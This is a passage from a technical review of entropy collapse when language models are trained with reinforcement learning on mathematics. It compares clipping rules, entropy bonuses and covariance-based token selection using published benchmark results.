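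Now suppose the bad option has disappeared, leaving the first option with a probability of 0.99 and the best option with 0.01. The average success rate is 80.2%, so the first option has a slightly negative advantage and the best option a positive one. Probability moves towards the best option at a rate of only 0.00004, about 2,500 times slower than the shift in the first stage. Training also can't reward the best option until the model samples it, and a group of eight answers at this position includes it only 8% of the time.

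Yao and colleagues simulated a three-option problem of this kind with two samples per step, and the simulation went through both stages. But the second stage requires one good option to have a higher reward than the other. If a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, two answers that are always correct have the same advantage, and the second stage never starts. The account is more plausible for single tokens within a longer answer, where one choice can lead to success more often than another.

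In the second stage of the example, entropy would rise as the two options approach equal probability, then fall as the better one keeps gaining probability.

To look for the two stages in a language model, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that calculates one importance ratio for each whole answer. They also ran versions of both methods that used only negative advantages. Entropy on the MATH test set fell and then rose under GSPO and both negative-only versions, but it fell and didn't recover under ordinary GRPO.

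This gives the theory limited support, because its formula describes GRPO without clipping, and GRPO showed only the first stage. The later rise under the other methods could come from their penalties or their different clipping. Cui and colleagues' 2,400-step runs also showed no recovery.

Higher entropy did not consistently improve coverage. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 60.0% for GSPO and 46.7% for GRPO, a difference of four problems. The two methods were equal on AIME 2024, and GSPO scored lower on the ARC-Challenge science benchmark, with 96.9% to GRPO's 100%.

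### Does low entropy cause the plateau?

There is good reason to suspect that entropy collapse limits performance. If a model gives nearly the same answer eight times, all eight usually get the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) claims that a lack of exploration makes performance level off or even decline, but its own measurements are correlations. For example, entropy tends to be high at self-checks and at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however".

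Low entropy reflects less varied output. Across four runs in *Revisiting Entropy* with different entropy settings, the rank correlation between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences averaged 0.88.

But successful training also lowers entropy. Suppose a model's most common answer to a problem is correct and appears 60% of the time. If training makes the model always give that answer, accuracy on the problem rises to 100% and the entropy of its answers falls to zero. Accuracy then stops improving because it is already at its maximum. Many such problems together could produce a curve like Cui and colleagues' even if low entropy doesn't limit improvement.

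*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains a model without correct answers, rewarding it only for low entropy. The paper concludes that this improves reasoning. If so, part of the early gain in ordinary RLVR may come simply from making the model's already likely answers more likely.

Experiments that control entropy are more informative than correlations. *Revisiting Entropy* used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its initial entropy of 0.37. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO, which shows that accuracy can improve without a fall in entropy. However, keeping entropy high barely raised the average over all five mathematics benchmarks, which was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO.

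The wider set of runs shows the same pattern. *Revisiting Entropy* gives scores for 19 trained versions of the Qwen model, which differ in clipping, entropy control and the weights on the advantages. Five ended with an entropy below 0.03 and nine with an entropy above 0.15. Their average scores were:

| Final entropy | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, pass@64 |
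|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 44.3 | 70.2 | 20.1 | 51.6 |
| Above 0.15 | 44.2 | 73.5 | 19.0 | 49.5 |

The other tasks were programming and following instructions, which the training data didn't cover. The runs differ in more than entropy, and the scores come from each run's best checkpoint on AIME 2025, not from the final step. But if entropy collapse had stopped models from improving, mathematics accuracy should still have differed visibly between runs. Scores differed visibly only in pass@64, where the high-entropy runs did better on mathematics and worse on the other tasks.

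One of the low-entropy runs used the method from *Reasoning with Exploration*, which adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration. In this test the method had the opposite effect, and the run ended with an entropy of 0.017, slightly below GRPO's. The run still had the second-highest mathematics accuracy of the 19, at 45.5%.

Correlations across the runs in *Revisiting Entropy* are also inconsistent. For Qwen, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on programming and +0.63 on following instructions. For Llama, it was −0.83 on following instructions, based on only six runs.

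Cui and colleagues' attempts to control entropy support the same conclusion. An entropy bonus of the right size and a KL penalty both kept entropy stable, but the bonus didn't improve accuracy and the penalty reduced it. The team's more selective methods raised accuracy, but the team saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

None of these experiments rules out longer-term harm from entropy collapse. The runs in *Revisiting Entropy* lasted about 400 steps on one set of mathematics problems. A model whose answers vary little might fall behind later, on problems that its usual approach can't solve.

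## How ratio clipping steers entropy

PPO and GRPO clip updates to keep the model close to the version that generated the training answers, but this also changes entropy. The upper bound blocks some updates that would reward tokens, and the lower bound blocks some that would penalise them. Both mostly affect unlikely tokens. Since rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy and penalising one lowers it, the upper bound reduces entropy and the lower bound helps maintain it. In experiments with the usual clipping range of 0.2 on both sides, the upper bound has had the stronger effect, so clipping adds to entropy collapse.

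### Which updates clipping removes

A token's importance ratio is its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. With a clipping range of 0.2, a rewarded token loses its gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a penalised token loses its gradient once the ratio drops below 0.8.

A token sampled at a probability of 0.01 therefore stops being reinforced once its probability reaches 0.012, a gain of only 0.002. The upper bound never limits a token sampled at a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because the token would need a probability greater than 1 to reach it. A token sampled at 0.9, for example, would have to reach 1.08.

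Likely tokens also approach the bounds more slowly. By the earlier formula for one position, a small step changes the sampled token's probability by a proportion of a(1 − 2p_k + S). For the five-token example, this gives:

| Probability at sampling | Rewards stop above | Penalties stop below | Proportional change per unit of a | Entropy change from a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.168 |
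| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.93 | +0.242 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.23 | +0.285 |
| 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.35 | +0.247 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 1.41 | +0.196 |

The same step changes the probability ratio six times as much for the token with probability 0.01 as for the one with probability 0.60. Clipping therefore mostly removes updates on low-probability tokens, where a reward would have raised entropy and a penalty would have lowered it.

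The lower bound also limits the squeezing effect. Once the token that started at 0.01 has fallen below 0.008, the bound prevents further penalties on it, which would mainly raise the probability of the most likely token.

Clipping removes only the gradient from a token's own sample, so updates from other answers can still push the token's probability past the bounds.

Clipping has no effect when each batch gets a single update, as in the strictly on-policy training that Wang and colleagues use. It can't be the only cause of entropy collapse, because entropy also fell in the *Revisiting Entropy* run with one update per batch.

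### Clip-higher

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known change to the clip range. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the model's answers to some prompts became nearly identical. They made 16 updates from each batch of answers, so the ratios had time to change. The tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. They argue that reducing the lower limit as well would let training push unlikely tokens to a probability of zero, leaving the model fewer options to sample.

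For a token at 0.01, the new limit is 0.0128 instead of 0.012. The difference is small within one batch but compounds over several. A token that rose exactly to the limit in every batch would take 13 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.1 with the old limit and 10 with the new one.

Clip-higher kept entropy higher but added little to measured accuracy. Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024. GRPO alone scored 30%. Ignoring answers cut off by the length limit raised this to 36%, clip-higher raised it to 38%, and three further changes raised it to 50%. Clip-higher's contribution might have been different if they had added it earlier or later.

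Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *CE-GPPO* by adding clip-higher to GRPO without the other changes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also lists clip-higher among three methods that reduced entropy collapse to varying degrees.

A higher limit can also raise entropy too far. In one of Su and colleagues' runs, entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high. Entropy behaved similarly in the Qwen3-8B-Base run that led Wu, Huang and colleagues to propose QAE.

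### A theorem about the two bounds

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect of each bound separately. Their formula uses the same entropy score as before, u_i = p_i · (H + log p_i), with average ū. At one position, the expected entropy change is proportional to

R + L − U

R is the change that the rewards and penalties would cause without clipping. L is the effect of the lower bound and U the effect of the upper bound:

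L = Σ_{i below} p_i · (average penalty on i) · (ū − u_i)

U = Σ_{i above} p_i · (average reward on i) · (ū − u_i)

The first sum covers tokens with ratios below the lower bound, and the second covers tokens with ratios above the upper bound. The averages count samples of the opposite sign as zero.

The last column of the table above shows the factor ū − u_i, which is the entropy change from rewarding token i. It is positive for unlikely tokens, so clipping them at the lower bound raises entropy and clipping them at the upper bound lowers it. Both effects are relative to the same update without clipping, so entropy can still fall when the lower bound is active.

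The sign can reverse if a likely token crosses a bound. Park and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen after one step on a sample of the most likely token if that token has nearly all the probability, which they call a "heavy head". The required probability depends mainly on vocabulary size. For 150,000 tokens and a small learning rate, it is about 98.7%.

Many positions meet this strict condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the top token had at least 99% probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. But entropy at these positions is already low and can't fall much further. Where several tokens are plausible, the proof doesn't apply, and the argument relies on the observation that clipped tokens usually have low probability.

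Park and colleagues also trained a network with random initial weights, whose next-token distribution is almost flat. Its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 during training, which they take as evidence that clipping affects entropy only when the distribution is peaked. But the test provides little evidence about clipping, because a flat distribution already has the maximum possible entropy. In that case u_i is zero for every token, so to first order no update can change the entropy, with or without clipping.

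### Training on random rewards

Random rewards can isolate the effect of clipping. If a coin flip decides whether an answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, the answer's advantage doesn't depend on its probability, and R averages zero.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in this way. With a clipping range of 0.2 on both sides, entropy fell even though the rewards contained no information. Tightening the upper bound lowered entropy, and tightening the lower bound raised it. When they removed the upper bound and kept the lower one at 0.2, entropy increased during training. Small Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy under symmetric clipping, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen.

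The upper bound probably has the larger effect for two reasons. A token reaches the upper bound of 1.2 when its log-probability rises by 0.18, but reaches the lower bound of 0.8 only when it falls by 0.22. PPO also multiplies each gradient by the importance ratio, so a reward blocked just above 1.2 would have had about 1.5 times the weight of an equally large penalty blocked just below 0.8.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper bound. This small correction can still determine the trend because the effects of random rewards and penalties on entropy mostly cancel, while clipping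 consistently pushes entropy in one direction.

The first-order formula predicts no average change in entropy without clipping, so it doesn't explain why entropy rose. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the rise to a second-order effect of noise. In their analysis, random rewards reduce the entropy of a fairly even distribution and increase that of a very peaked one. With two tokens, the effect changes from a decrease to an increase when the more likely token's probability passes about 0.82.

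Their results also show that removing both bounds can destabilize training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

(It is surprising that random rewards improved accuracy at all. Chen, Li and colleagues saw gains in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell, and conclude that entropy doesn't determine accuracy.)

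### Changing the bounds with real rewards

The theorem assumes separate logits and plain gradient steps, so Park and colleagues also measured the effect of clipping on a real model trained with AdamW. They made one update to Qwen2.5-3B using correct rewards, then copied the model and the optimiser's state four times. They gave each copy a second update from the same data, using no clipping for the first copy, only the lower bound for the second, only the upper bound for the third, and both bounds for the fourth. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and data.

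The lower bound raised entropy by an average of 0.0005 to 0.0006 in that update, and the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015. This is the strongest evidence that clipping itself affects entropy, because the copies differed in nothing else.

In full training runs with correct rewards, removing the upper bound kept entropy higher than with standard clipping, and removing the lower bound made it lower. Entropy still fell without the upper bound, although it had risen in the same set-up with random rewards. The correct rewards therefore also lowered entropy, as the covariance formula predicts when more likely tokens are more often correct.

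Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with one bound removed at a time. The scores are averages over four benchmarks and three training runs, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Clipping | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower bound | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| No upper bound | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

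Without the upper bound, the model solved more problems within 32 attempts (pass@32) and was about as accurate on a single attempt. On MATH500 alone, however, pass@32 was slightly lower and varied widely between runs.

DAPO left the lower bound unchanged, but tightening it also preserves entropy. Park and colleagues tested 15 combinations on GSM8K, with the lower range between 0.1 and 0.3 and the upper range between 0.2 and 0.3. Settings with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32, but average accuracy showed no clear trend. Tightening the lower range to 0.1 made entropy explode at all three upper settings, while 0.15 did not.

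These results also support the earlier suggestion that clipping contributes to the entropy gap between positive-only and negative-only training, but none of the experiments measured how much it contributes.

### BAPO: bounds that adjust during training

Fixed bounds may suit one stage of training better than another. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in off-policy training, where the model learns from answers written by older versions of itself. As the answers got older, GRPO clipped more tokens, entropy fell faster and training became unstable. Loosening the upper bound slowed the fall in entropy and improved performance, while loosening the lower bound did the opposite.

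Xi and colleagues also found that penalties contributed more to the loss than rewards did. GRPO's advantages balance across the answers in a group, but wrong answers tend to be longer because the model writes more on hard problems. More tokens therefore receive penalties than rewards.

BAPO sets new bounds for each update. It starts by allowing ratios between 0.6 and 1.2 and calculates the share of the loss that comes from rewarded tokens. If that share is below 40%, it raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, to at most 3.0, and the lower limit in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9. It stops when the share reaches 40% or the limits can't move further. At the highest upper limit, a rewarded token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.03 before its gradient disappears. Raising the lower limit removes more of the penalties.

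The target controls the balance between rewards and penalties and affects entropy only indirectly. The published formula also multiplies each token's contribution by its probability at sampling, so the unlikely tokens that clipping mostly affects have little influence on how far the method moves the bounds.

Xi and colleagues tested BAPO on two of their own models, which they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions. The scores are average accuracy over 16 answers per problem:

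| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

BAPO beat GRPO by 1.2 to 3.3 points. It also beat clip-higher in separate runs with answers of different ages. Clip-higher's upper limit is 1.28 and BAPO's can reach 3.0, so some of BAPO's lead over clip-higher may come from the wider range rather than from adjusting it.

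### CE-GPPO: keeping part of the clipped gradient

BAPO still removes the whole gradient once a token crosses a bound. Su and colleagues instead keep a limited gradient outside the range. In their method, CE-GPPO, the importance ratio no longer scales the gradient of a clipped token. A fixed weight does so instead:

- β₁ · (1 − ε) for a penalised token below the lower bound
- β₂ · (1 + ε) for a rewarded token above the upper bound

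Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero reduces CE-GPPO to ordinary PPO. If ε is 0.2, β₁ is 0.5 and β₂ is 1, a rewarded token with a ratio of 1.5 has a weight of 1.5 without clipping, 0 with PPO and 1.2 with CE-GPPO. A penalised token with a ratio of 0.6 has a weight of 0.6 without clipping, 0 with PPO and 0.4 with CE-GPPO.

Restoring the rewards raises entropy, and restoring the penalties lowers it. Su and colleagues restore some of the penalties because they attribute entropy explosion to the loss of these updates. The two coefficients control the increase and the decrease separately.

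They trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on about 30,000 mathematics problems for up to 1,000 steps. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, with β₂ set to 1 throughout:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2 | 60.8 |
| GRPO | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.5 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.75 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

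Both versions of CE-GPPO beat clip-higher, though the better value of β₁ depended on the model.

Other settings changed entropy as expected. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, which favours penalties, the 1.5B model's entropy fell quickly and its accuracy soon declined. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, the 7B model's entropy rose early in training without a clear gain in accuracy. Raising β₁ from 0 to 0.5 at step 585 of such a run stopped the rise and improved accuracy further. Su and colleagues therefore recommend keeping entropy high at first and letting it fall later.

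An entropy bonus was harder to tune on the 7B model. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy still fell to about 0.06, as it did under plain GRPO, and with 0.003 it exploded.

Limiting the size of the gradients was not enough to keep training stable. CISPO, which also limits the weight on each token without removing its gradient, collapsed late in training and averaged 47.6% with the 1.5B model. Its weight for penalised tokens below the lower bound is 0.8, twice that of CE-GPPO with β₁ = 0.5, which could have contributed to the collapse. But the methods also treat tokens that have moved against their advantage differently. When a penalised token has become more likely, for example, CISPO limits the weight on the penalty to 1.2, while CE-GPPO, like PPO, lets it grow with the ratio.

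## Limiting the tokens that drive entropy down

Ratio clipping changes entropy as a side effect. Other methods control entropy directly, by adding a term to the objective, weakening the updates on a few selected tokens, or choosing which answers to train on. Most of them prevent collapse, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. The papers that introduced them report gains of up to 15 points on a single test, while a later comparison on one model found almost no gain.

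### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient α. Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01, entropy exploded. At 0.005, entropy held steady, but the model was no more accurate than without the bonus.

The right value also differs between set-ups. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously later in training. Su and colleagues found a similarly narrow range for their 7B model.

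The size of the vocabulary helps explain why the usable range is so narrow. Suppose the average advantage A_i of each token at a position stays fixed. The distribution that maximises the average advantage plus α times the entropy then gives token i a probability proportional to exp(A_i/α). If one token is best and each of 150,000 others has an advantage 0.05 lower, the others together get 0.9% of the probability at α = 0.003 and 87% at α = 0.005. A training run may stop long before it reaches this distribution, but the example shows how a small increase in α can move most of the probability to worse tokens. Li and colleagues cite a related conclusion from a 2025 analysis by Han Shen, that entropy bonuses work well only when there are few actions to choose from.

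An adaptive entropy bonus adjusts its coefficient α during training instead of fixing it in advance. *Revisiting Entropy* applies the bonus only while entropy is below a threshold. It raises α by a set amount at each step below the threshold and lowers it by the same amount at each step above.

Cui and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. A likely reason is that the penalty discourages every change from the original model, including the ones that correct its mistakes.

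### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues then looked for a more selective method. For each sampled token in a batch, they calculate

c_i = (log p_i − average log p) · (A_i − average A)

where both averages cover all the tokens in the batch. The average of c_i is the batch's covariance between log-probability and advantage, and a positive covariance should mean that entropy falls.

A few tokens have extremely high values. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step:

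| Tokens, ranked by c_i | Average c_i |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

The top half of tokens contributes 0.076 to the average covariance and the bottom half about −0.073, leaving about 0.003. The top 0.2% contributes 0.006, twice that average, so small changes to the extreme tokens could reverse the sign of the covariance.

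Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are two ways to weaken these updates:

- Clip-Cov finds the tokens with c_i between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random and removes their gradients. The number it picks equals 0.02% of all the tokens in the batch.
- KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest c_i and adds a penalty for moving away from the probability they had when the model sampled them. It selects 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model.

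In the published code, KL-Cov's penalty is the absolute difference between a token's current and original log-probability, with a coefficient of 1. Its gradient with respect to the current log-probability therefore has a size of 1 whenever the two differ. For example, if a selected token has an advantage of −0.58 and has already become slightly less likely, its own update lowers its log-probability with a strength of about 0.58, while the penalty raises it with a strength of 1, so the token becomes more likely overall. The penalty has no effect on the first update after sampling, when the difference is zero, whereas Clip-Cov works on every update.

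Cui and colleagues trained both Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, with 256 prompts per batch, eight answers per prompt and eight updates per batch. They tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks. The averages printed in the paper differ from the plain means of the seven scores, so the table gives both:

| Method | 7B, printed average | 7B, plain mean | 32B, printed average | 32B, plain mean |
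|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Both methods beat GRPO and clip-higher, but which of the two is better for the 7B model depends on how the scores are averaged. The largest gains came from the 32B model on the two AIME tests, where KL-Cov raised accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% and from 16.2% to 30.8%. After entropy levelled off under GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Clip-higher also raised entropy and helped early on, but training became unstable and accuracy later declined.

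Both methods are easy to adopt. *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, includes scripts that run KL-Cov on models of both sizes.

### Which tokens have a high covariance

Cui and colleagues usually illustrate high covariance with a likely token that has a high advantage. But the tokens their methods select are mostly unlikely ones in wrong answers. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.4, the average advantage is zero, and two of eight answers are correct:

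| Sampled token | Advantage | c_i |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.99, correct answer | +1.73 | +0.67 |
| Probability 0.99, wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.23 |
| Probability 0.01, correct answer | +1.73 | −7.27 |
| Probability 0.01, wrong answer | −0.58 | +2.44 |

A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a likely token's log-probability can be at most 0.4 above the average here. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, which limits c_i for a likely token to 1.06. Clip-Cov's lower limit on c_i is 1, so almost every token it can select is an unlikely one with a negative advantage. According to the four-case table, penalizing such tokens lowers entropy and causes squeezing.

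The covariance alone doesn't explain how much Clip-Cov raises entropy. Even if every token it removed had a c_i of 5, the batch average would fall by only 0.0002 × 5 = 0.001, from 0.003 to 0.002, so entropy should keep falling at about two thirds of its previous rate. These figures describe only the first step, and the batch covariance is a poor predictor of entropy changes.

The lack of ratio clipping could be part of the explanation. The published formulas for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov leave it out, as does the code for KL-Cov, but the code for Clip-Cov keeps it. In *Revisiting Entropy*, switching off ratio clipping alone raised GRPO's final entropy from 0.018 to 0.067. Cui and colleagues didn't report a run with neither ratio clipping nor covariance control, so their results don't show how much the choice of tokens matters.

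### Clipping by entropy score

Wang and colleagues choose tokens with the entropy score, u_k = p_k · (H + log p_k), which takes account of the distribution at each position. They propose two rules:

- Clip_B compares u_k with its average over the batch. It removes a token's gradient if the difference exceeds a set number of standard deviations.
- Clip_V first subtracts ū, the average score at that position, and then applies the same kind of limit to u_k − ū. This difference determines the first-order entropy change from a sampled token.

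In the five-token example, penalising the token with probability 0.10 lowers entropy the most. If all five tokens appeared in wrong answers, tightening Clip_V's limit on negative values would remove the penalty on that token first. The covariance methods rank the 0.01 token highest, because it has the lowest log-probability.

Entropy normally falls during training, so Wang and colleagues apply both rules to wrong answers to remove penalties that contribute to the fall. The rules have separate limits for high and low scores. In wrong answers, the limit on low scores protects entropy, while a tight limit on high scores would reduce it by removing penalties on confident mistakes. Applying the rules to correct answers instead would remove rewards for likely tokens. When Wang and colleagues removed all such rewards in an earlier experiment, entropy rose out of control.

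They trained two Qwen2.5 Instruct models strictly on-policy, so ratio clipping had no effect on these results. They measured average accuracy and pass@k with 32 answers per problem on AIME and eight on a set of 500 held-out problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then pass@k:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 500 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 16.9 / 50.0 | 15.4 / 50.0 | 48.0 / 76.8 |
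| 7B, Clip_B | 19.7 / 56.7 | 16.4 / 53.3 | 49.7 / 80.2 |
| 7B, Clip_V | 18.1 / 53.3 | 15.9 / 56.7 | 49.7 / 79.0 |
| 14B, GRPO | 22.5 / 66.3 | 17.6 / 50.0 | 53.0 / 84.0 |
| 14B, Clip_B | 23.3 / 66.7 | 20.6 / 56.7 | 60.4 / 85.6 |
| 14B, Clip_V | 23.4 / 66.7 | 21.4 / 56.7 | 61.9 / 86.6 |

Both rules improved every score. On the held-out set, which is the most informative because it has far more problems than AIME, the 14B model gained 7.4 points of accuracy with Clip_B and 9.0 with Clip_V. The more exact rule was not consistently better, since Clip_B usually scored higher with the 7B model and Clip_V with the 14B model.

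With Clip_B, the 7B model also had fewer problems that it always solved or always failed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of exploration. If the same happens on training problems, more of them would contribute to training, because the model learns nothing under GRPO from a group in which every answer gets the same reward.

### Reweighting rewards, and a side-by-side test

The simplest alternative changes the balance between rewards and penalties without using token probabilities. *Revisiting Entropy* introduces Progressive Advantage Reweighting (called Positive-Advantage Reweighting in another version of the paper), which multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ. In one variant, λ is 0 for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1. In the other, it rises from 0 in the first epoch to 1 in the last, so a five-epoch run uses 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75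 and 1. Weighted-REINFORCE keeps the positive weight at 0.1 throughout training.

The paper compares this method with several others on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four updates per batch. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO without ratio clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
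| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Random removal of rewards | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Reweighting, first variant | 0.330 | 44.9 | 72.0 |
| Reweighting, second variant | 0.052 | 45.1 | 72.1 |

All nine alternatives kept entropy higher than GRPO did, but none improved accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Pass@64 rose in every case, most with Clip-Cov. On the programming and instruction-following tests, which the training data didn't cover, all nine were less accurate than GRPO.

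As a control for Clip-Cov, the random-removal run removed the gradients of the same proportion of tokens, picked at random from those with positive advantages. Its accuracy matched Clip-Cov's, but its entropy and pass@64 were lower. Clip-Cov's method of selecting tokens therefore seems to help preserve variety, though a single pair of runs can't establish this.

The first reweighting variant also tests Zhu and colleagues' suggestion to start with negative-only training and add rewards later. In this run, the warm-up did not improve mathematics accuracy, and pass@64 on the other tasks fell to 46.5%, compared with 52.5% for GRPO.

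These results are much less favourable to Clip-Cov and KL-Cov than those Cui and colleagues reported. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different base models, numbers of updates and maximum answer lengths. Li and colleagues also reported modest results. With Qwen3-4B-Base, adding Clip-Cov to GRPO raised average accuracy from 47.2% to 48.2% but lowered pass@32 from 74.0% to 71.7%.

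### Following an entropy schedule

Li and colleagues control entropy by choosing which answers to train on. Their method, Entrocraft, compares the entropy of each batch with a target range. It discards answers with positive advantages if entropy is too low and those with negative advantages if entropy is too high. Within the range, it keeps all the answers.

Entrocraft therefore switches between negative-only training, positive-only training and ordinary GRPO. It needs no extra loss term or token-level formula, and discarding answers saves some computation. It relies on the practical differences between positive-only and negative-only training described earlier, because it needs rewards to lower entropy and penalties to raise it.

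Because entropy responds within a few steps, Li and colleagues could test different schedules for its target. They compared a fixed target of 0.5 with two schedules that lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and one along a cosine curve. The fixed target worked at first, but after about 200,000 training problems entropy began to fluctuate sharply and accuracy dropped. As the model improved, it gave fewer wrong answers, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few samples. Both declining schedules remained stable beyond 400,000 problems, and the linear one did slightly better.

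The longer runs also bear on whether entropy collapse eventually limits accuracy. These are the scores on the MATH-500 benchmark as training continued:

| Training problems | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | Entrocraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| 200,000 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| 300,000 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| 400,000 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 79.9 |

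After the first 100,000 problems, GRPO gained 1.4 points, while clip-higher gained 2.8 and Entrocraft 3.0. Over the same period, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 9.9% to 9.4%, while Entrocraft's rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. These results are better evidence that collapse does long-term harm than the shorter runs described earlier, though the methods differ in more than their entropy.

Clip-Cov had the highest MATH-500 score after 300,000 training problems, but its score then fell by 2.2 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a late entropy explosion. But its AIME 2025 score rose from 14.2% to 15.0% over the same interval, so the explosion didn't lower scores on every test.

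The main results for Entrocraft are less consistent than the long-run table suggests. In the shorter experiments, it raised the 4B model's average over three mathematics tests from 47.2% to 53.5%. Li and colleagues point out that this beats the 50.0% scored by an 8B model trained with GRPO. But the 8B model reached only 51.9% with Entrocraft, which is also below the 4B model's score. The settings may have suited the 4B model especially well, or its score may have been lucky because the tests were small.

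Training data can also be used to steer entropy. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, found that entropy was much lower when a model trained on 32 problems from a subject than when it trained on 1,000. They added 384 common-sense questions that the model solved about half the time and was uncertain about while answering. They also gave an answer extra reward if its token-by-token pattern of entropy changes was closer to that of a common-sense answer than to that of any other answer in the subject.

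The extra questions preserved variety, and with Qwen3-4B-Base they raised average accuracy on programming from 47.4% to 53.4%, above the 51.0% from training on 1,000 programming problems. In medicine, they couldn't replace knowledge of the subject. They raised accuracy from 49.2% to 50.8%, well below the 56.7% from training on 1,000 medical problems.

### Numerical precision

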